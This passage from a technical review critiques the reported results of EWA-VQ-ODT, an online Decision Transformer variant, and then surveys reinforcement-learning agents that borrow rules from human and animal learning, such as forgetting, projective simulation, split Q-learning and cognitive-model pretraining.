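An ODT trained only on the recordings should therefore score about 69 on Walker2d, but Aref and Mandayam's baseline scored less than 2. Their averages include early tests, and they describe their returns as geometric means, which are lower than ordinary averages, but neither difference comes close to explaining the gap. The return of 1,344 on Hopper is also below the 1,729 to 2,059 that robomimic, an open-source library for robot learning, reports for four standard methods trained on the same recordings without any practice.

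The likely cause is short training. Aref and Mandayam's appendix describes these as quick runs, with ten iterations of 30 network updates each, or 300 in all. Zheng and colleagues made 300 updates after every practice episode. Episodes last at most 1,000 steps, so their 200,000 steps of practice took at least 200 episodes and 60,000 updates. If Aref and Mandayam's agents also played one episode per iteration, they practised for about 3,600 steps on Hopper and 1,200 on Walker2d. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was also supposed to rise gradually over 10,000 updates. If that count began with practice, the rate never exceeded 3 per cent of its full value.

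Aref and Mandayam don't report how long their agents trained on the recordings before practising. For Walker2d it can't have been enough, since both agents fell over in the first seventh of a full episode. The results therefore come from agents that had hardly learned the task, and the larger improvement came on the task where the agents were worst. The memory kept the Walker2d agent upright for 47 more steps, but it might either help or hinder a network that has already learned to walk. Aref and Mandayam mention that performance can get worse late in training if the bias or the codes are badly tuned.

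The Hopper result is closer to normal performance, but the 2.7-point gap is too small to establish with three seeds. In Zheng and colleagues' ten runs, Hopper scores after training on the recordings had a standard deviation of about 3.3 points. If Aref and Mandayam's runs vary as much, the difference between two averages of three runs has a standard error of 2.7 points, the same size as the gap.

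### Would any bias have helped?

Even a reliable improvement would not show that remembering outcomes caused it. One reward in the table with codes A and B was negative, but if the software uses raw rewards, nearly every past action gets a positive bias, whatever it achieved, while states and returns-to-go get none. If the network originally gave a third of its attention to each kind of item, a bias of 0.5 on all the actions would raise their share to 45 per cent. The agent might then do better because it paid more attention to its own recent movements, which could make its motion smoother.

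The scores could also give the network a rough measure of how far into the episode it is, since they start at zero and mostly grow during the first 60 steps or so. The Walker2d agent has no other direct signal of this, because Aref and Mandayam, like Zheng and colleagues, removed the part of the input that marks each item's position in time.

An ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a system, could check these explanations. One could give every action the same constant bias. Another could keep the real scores but assign them to the wrong codes, which would preserve their size and growth but lose the information about which actions succeeded. If either did as well as EWA-VQ-ODT, the memory of outcomes would not be responsible for the gain. Aref and Mandayam refer readers to ablations when they describe the bias, but neither the paper nor its appendix contains any. They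 also did not test other values of f or compare their rule with one that kept N(t).

EWA-VQ-ODT was compared with only one baseline, so it is hard to judge whether the method is worth using. Before it appeared, *Reinforcement Learning Gradients as Vitamin for Online Finetuning Decision Transformers* had already proposed improving ODT's practice stage with ordinary RL updates, which push the network directly towards actions that earn more reward. *Online Finetuning Decision Transformers with Pure RL Gradients* (2026) drops ODT's prediction objective during practice. It identifies the relabelling of episodes as an obstacle to RL updates, and reports better results than earlier online Decision Transformers on several benchmarks. Both methods use rewards to change the network's weights, so what the agent learns about an action can depend on the state and lasts beyond the episode, whereas the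 scores in EWA-VQ-ODT ignore the state and last only for the episode. As of December 2026, no one seems to have published a replication of EWA-VQ-ODT or a comparison of it with these methods.

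## Other artificial learners that borrow rules from human and animal learning

EWA-VQ-ODT is one of many artificial agents whose designers borrowed from research on how people or animals learn. The borrowed idea can affect the agent's training data, its goal, the partners it practises with or the formula that updates its scores. Some of these agents use rules that are EWA with certain parameters fixed.

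### Three update rules beside EWA's

The table shows how each rule changes an action's score, A, when the agent faces the same situation every round and receives the reward, r, immediately. The other letters are the rules' settings.

| Rule | New score of the chosen action | New score of an unchosen action |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Q-learning | (1 − α)A + αr | A |
| Q-learning with forgetting | (1 − α)A + αr | (1 − α)A |
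| EWA with δ = 0, κ = 0 and N settled | φA + (1 − φ)r | φA |
| Projective simulation, simplest form | (1 − γ)A + r | (1 − γ)A |
| EWA with δ = 0, κ = 1 and N(0) = 1 | φA + r | φA |
| Split Q-learning, for each of two scores | (m − α)A + αwr | A |

Q-learning with forgetting is equivalent to averaged choice reinforcement, with α = 1 − φ. Plain Q-learning lies outside the EWA cube, but it falls inside if the values of unchosen actions decay at the same rate. Projective simulation corresponds to cumulative choice reinforcement, with γ = 1 − φ. None of the three borrowed rules gives any weight to foregone payoffs.

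### Fading values, from rats to RL agents

Makoto Ito and Kenji Doya introduced the forgetting rule in 2009 to describe how rats choose. In *Parallel Representation of Value-Based and Finite State-Based Strategies*, Ito and Doya (2015) analysed 34,459 choices by seven rats, which poked their noses into a left or right hole to get a food pellet. One hole delivered a pellet more often than the other (90 per cent against 50, or 50 against 10), and the probabilities changed once a rat chose the better hole in 80 per cent of its recent trials.

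In the fitted rule, all values halve in each trial, a pellet counts as 2.1 and a missing pellet as −1.0. A neglected hole's value therefore drifts to zero, the value of a hole that gives a pellet 32 per cent of the time. The rule thus undervalues a neglected hole that gives a pellet half the time and overvalues one that gives a pellet a tenth of the time. When Ito and Doya let chosen and unchosen values fade at different rates, chosen values lost 50 per cent per trial and unchosen ones 20 per cent. Xie found the opposite pattern in people, with the values of unchosen actions fading much faster.

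On sessions held out of the fitting, the forgetting rule with slowly drifting parameters predicted better than the other Q-learning models. A finite-state model, which doesn't use action values, did better still. It treats the rat as always being in one of a few internal states, each with its own choice probabilities. In one state, the rat chooses left 88 per cent of the time. If left fails, it often moves to a second state, in which it usually chooses right, and it returns to the first if right fails too. Four states were enough for the model to predict better than the forgetting rule. When the models simulated whole sessions, only the finite-state model reproduced the main pattern in the rats' choices.

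*Forgetting in Reinforcement Learning Links Sustained Dopamine Signals to Motivation* cites theoretical work suggesting that an agent needs to forget in order to earn the most reward when the environment changes. Whether forgetting helps depends on the value that neglected options fade to. Suppose an agent with λ = 5 values option A at 0.6 and option B, which it hasn't tried lately, at 0.3. It tries B 18 per cent of the time. If B's value fades to zero, the agent tries B only 5 per cent of the time and is less likely to notice any improvement in B. If B's value fades to 0.5, the agent tries B 38 per cent of the time.

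*Reinforcement Learning With Parsimonious Computation and a Forgetting Process* estimates this resting value from people's choices. Raising it by some amount has the same effect on choices as subtracting that amount from every reward and every starting value, so estimating it is again the problem of where zero lies on the payoff scale.

*Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026) adapts forgetting to RL agents that move through many situations. Fading only the unchosen actions in the current situation would leave old values unchanged in situations the agent hasn't visited for a long time. The method therefore also picks a random situation at each step and fades the values of all the actions there towards a baseline.

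*Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* derives a forgetting rule from a neural network with only two units. After a reward, the chosen option's value shrinks by a fixed share and gains 1, as in cumulative choice reinforcement, while the other option's value falls slightly. After a failure, the chosen option's value moves part of the way towards the other's. If the values are 2 and 1 and it moves 30% of the way each time, one failure lowers the chosen option's value from 2 to 1.7 and a second lowers it to 1.49. Repeated failure therefore moves the player towards indifference between the options but never makes it prefer the other. EWA with δ = 0 does the same if a failure counts as a payoff of zero, because both attractions then shrink at the same rate.

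### Projective simulation

Projective simulation is a design for learning agents that physicists in Innsbruck have developed since 2011. The agent's memory is a network of "clips", which stand for observations, actions or intermediate thoughts. To decide, the agent hops at random from clip to clip, favouring strong connections, until it reaches an action. In the standard update, given by LeMaitre, Krumm and Briegel (2024) in *Multi-Excitation Projective Simulation with a Many-Body Physics-Inspired Inductive Bias*, every connection loses a share γ of the difference between its current and starting strength, and the connections on the path just taken gain the reward.

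The agent follows the basic model that Roth and Erev published in 1995 if each observation connects directly to the actions, nothing fades, and the agent chooses in proportion to connection strength. If it uses the logit rule instead, it follows cumulative choice reinforcement, and the starting strength has no effect because it adds the same amount to every action's score.

Suppose an agent sees a symbol and must guard the left or right door. Its connections from the symbol to the two doors both start at 1, and it has earned a reward of 1 for guarding the left door 100 times in a row. Without forgetting, the connections are 101 and 1. With γ = 0.1 they are 11 and 1, so the agent picks the wrong door 8 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent without forgetting. If the symbol then changes its meaning, the agent that forgets has a 31 per cent chance of picking the right door after 20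 rounds, even if it has not yet been rewarded there, while the other agent's chance is still 1 per cent.

*Adaptive quantum computation in changing environments using projective simulation* (2014) studies the same trade-off in a quantum-computing task where an external field changes. The agent could follow slow changes, but when the field changed too fast for the agent to sample the new rewards, it learned only the average over time.

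Projective simulation also has a way to handle delayed rewards, which EWA lacks. Each connection keeps a "glow" after use, and later rewards strengthen it in proportion to the glow that remains. If the glow fades by 10 per cent per step, an action is still credited with 21 per cent of a reward that arrives 15 steps later, whereas the memory in EWA-VQ-ODT would give it no credit.

In early comparisons, projective simulation performed about as well as standard RL methods. *Projective simulation for artificial intelligence* (2011) found it competitive on simple tasks with two methods that speed up Q-learning, one by replaying past experience and the other by practising in an imagined world. In *Projective simulation for classical learning agents*, Mautner, Makmal and colleagues (2013) found it similarly competitive with Q-learning itself.

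Melnikov, Makmal and Briegel (2018) tested projective simulation on finding a way through a grid and driving an underpowered car up a hill, in *Benchmarking projective simulation in navigation problems*. It performed about as well as Q-learning and the closely related SARSA, but finding good settings took 10 to 100 times less computation. This is a practical gain, but it is not the same as learning more from the same experience.

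### Separate scores for reward and punishment

In *A Story of Two Streams*, Lin, Cecchi and colleagues (2019) based their split Q-learning on evidence that the brain processes reward and punishment differently. The agent keeps one score for rewards and another for penalties, and chooses the action with the highest sum of the two. Each score has its own weight on the past (m in the table) and on the latest outcome (w). These weights resemble φ and the payoff scale in EWA, but the weight on the past applies only to the chosen action. They name some settings after disorders but don't claim that the models capture the disorders accurately.

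With all the weights at 1, the two updates add up to plain Q-learning except when the agent looks ahead, because each score then uses the next action that is best by that score alone. Suppose one next action has a reward of 10 and a penalty of 12, and another has a reward of 1 and no penalty. The best achievable total is 1, but split Q-learning combines the first action's reward with the second's lack of penalty and estimates 10.

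Lin and colleagues ran 100 random scenarios in which an agent first chooses left or right and then collects rewards from a distribution with two peaks. Plain Q-learning beat standard split Q-learning in 63 scenarios, and it beat each of the seven disorder-inspired settings in 72 to 94. After the first choice there is only one action to take, so standard split Q-learning, as written, should behave the same as plain Q-learning here. The difference between their results may therefore come from chance or from details of the software.

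They also used the Iowa Gambling Task, in which two decks of cards lose 25 points per card on average and two gain 25. The best setting averaged 1,146 points over 500 cards, only slightly better than choosing decks at random, which would average zero. Always choosing a good deck would earn about 12,500.

Split Q-learning did better in the video game Pac-Man, where it scored higher than plain Q-learning in a stable version and in three versions whose rewards changed every ten rounds. When the changes could turn rewards into penalties and vice versa, some settings did even better than the standard one, including one that keeps only a fifth of its old scores. This fits the idea that fast forgetting helps when conditions reverse. But split Q-learning received rewards and penalties separately, while plain Q-learning received only their sum, so some of the advantage may come from the extra information.

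### Pretraining on simulated choices

Engineers can also keep the agent's learning rule unchanged and use the borrowed theory to generate training data. Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, did this for a neural network that predicts how often people choose one gamble over another. They used a psychological model called BEAST to predict people's choices for about 100,000 invented pairs of gambles, trained the network to imitate those predictions, and then adjusted it slightly using real choices.

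BEAST estimates each gamble's average value and adds a few common tendencies, such as expecting the worst outcome or avoiding immediate regret. It is not a learning rule, but the human choices did involve some learning. In the prediction contests the study used, people chose 25 times between the same two gambles, and for the last 20 choices they saw both the payoff they received and the one they missed.

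On a 2015 contest with 90 pairs of gambles, an ordinary network trained only on the human data had a typical error of 27 percentage points in predicting how often people chose each gamble, compared with 10 for BEAST and 7 for the pretrained network. Bourgin and colleagues then collected over 240,000 choices on 13,006 pairs and measured how the benefit of pretraining changed with the amount of human data. The errors below are mean squared errors.

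| Share of the human training data used | Error without pretraining | Error with pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent (about 100 pairs) | 0.039 | 0.016 |
| 100 per cent (about 10,400 pairs) | 0.00947 | 0.00945 |

Pretraining cut error by more than half when human data were scarce but barely reduced it when they were plentiful. It also sped up training on the full data set, which Bourgin and colleagues had not expected.

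The same idea works for learning tasks. *Harnessing the flexibility of neural networks to predict dynamic theoretical parameters* trains a network on choices by simulated RL learners with known parameters, then freezes it and gives it real people's choices. The network predicts each choice and estimates the person's parameters trial by trial. Salmon reported that learning changes during an experiment, and this method could help researchers track those changes. Researchers could train the network on simulated EWA players instead, but it would then describe all behaviour with EWA parameters, including behaviour that EWA cannot produce.

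### Limited agents and human-like goals

People have limited memory and attention, and an agent's training objective can include similar limits. Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning*, trained a recurrent network on many short gambling problems until it could learn a new problem without changing its weights. They limited how much information the weights could hold, so training had to find the best learning method within that limit.

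Networks with very little room chose noisily between options based on each option's average payoff, much like a player using the logit rule. In networks with more room, choices also depended on the uncertainty about each option. Binz and Schulz compared the networks with 44 people who each played 20 problems of ten rounds, and their model described 32 of them best. The typical probability of the observed choices was about 0.73 under their model and about 0.70 under the best rival.

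A tighter limit can only reduce the reward a network earns on the problems it trained on, but it helps the network describe human behavior. In the Iowa Gambling Task, networks with a tighter limit chose the bad decks more often, as patients with damage to the lower front of the brain do.

In games, a limitation can also raise earnings, because the other player reacts to it. *Evolution of noisy learning in games* lets the equivalent of λ evolve under four special cases of EWA. Under each rule, evolution settled on a moderate λ in some games instead of favoring ever more accurate choices. This was especially common in games with more than one equilibrium, such as those where each player wants the other to give way.

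*Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) gives some agents human-like preferences from prospect theory and pairs them with ordinary RL agents. In one-off games, the agents played as expected. In a repeated game of Chicken, where each player does best if only the other backs down, separate runs ended differently, some with fixed choices and others with random mixtures. The unexpected mixing did not occur in the runs where the human-like preferences often changed the agent's action, so those preferences may not have caused it.

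### Practising with simulated people

An agent that will work with people can practise with simulated people first. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) fits a model that can generate many styles of human partner, then uses RL to train the agent to cooperate with a new generated partner in each episode. The agent learns to respond to human behaviour without imitating it.

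*Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024) took this approach to managing a shared resource, then tested the agent with real groups over 40 rounds. The first simulated players had never experienced the best allocation methods, so the researchers trained new ones on data from 453 more groups that had, and used them to train a second agent. That agent produced a large surplus, but participants clearly preferred a simpler method. The simulated players were a good guide to what people would contribute, but the agent's objective did not include how people would feel about its method.

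Neither project used EWA for its simulated people. The Bonn experiments suggest caution about doing so, because simulated groups of self-tuning EWA players behaved very differently from real groups. An agent trained against such players would learn to respond to behavior it would rarely encounter in real people.

Recent work on language-model agents mostly compares them with EWA instead of building EWA into them. *The Influence of Human-inspired Agentic Sophistication in LLM-driven Strategic Reasoners* compared self-tuning EWA with two Claude models, Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 3.7, in a two-player guessing game. EWA's guesses averaged 11 and varied little, while people's averaged 29 and varied widely. EWA never guessed 0, although 12 per cent of students and 38 per cent of experts did. Haiku 3.5, when given a detailed character description and human-inspired reasoning steps, came very close to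 people's average depth of reasoning, but adding such features did not help consistently.

People played the game only once, so this does not test EWA as a learning model. EWA's guesses therefore depended on the starting attractions, which came from a different model with settings estimated on games with more players.

### When a borrowed rule helps and when it hurts

A borrowed rule should help most when an agent has little data, because the rule fills in what the agent hasn't learned yet. The pretraining results strongly support this, since the same method made a large difference with 100 pairs of gambles and almost none with 10,400. The EWA-VQ-ODT results are compatible with it, since the gain was largest for the agents that had learned least, but those tests didn't vary the amount of data or the type of bias.

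The evidence on changing conditions is more mixed. Forgetting helps projective simulation relearn, and the most forgetful split Q-learning agents did well when rewards reversed. But split Q-learning also beat plain Q-learning in the stable version of Pac-Man, so its advantage cannot come only from adapting to change.

Forgetting should hurt when there are many actions. If an agent tries its actions in turn and scores keep 90 per cent of their value per round, then with two actions, each score keeps 81 per cent of its value until the agent tries that action again. With 50 actions, it keeps 0.5 per cent. None of these studies tested this by varying the number of actions, although LeMaitre and colleagues acknowledge that methods with a separate score for every case scale badly.

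*A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) notes that other learning models may reproduce the human behaviour that RL models explain, and calls for a systematic comparison. That comparison should record where the borrowed rule enters the learning process, because this determines whether more data can correct the rule's mistakes. Training on human choices can gradually overwrite what a network learned from BEAST, but a fixed update rule keeps its bias however much data arrives. For example, an agent whose values for unchosen actions fade will keep undervaluing good actions that it rarely takes. *On the convergence of projective-simulation-based reinforcement learning in Markov decision processes* (2019) similarly considers a projective simulation agent unlikely to match exactly the long-run optimum that Q-learning aims for, unless its designers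 adjusted the model.
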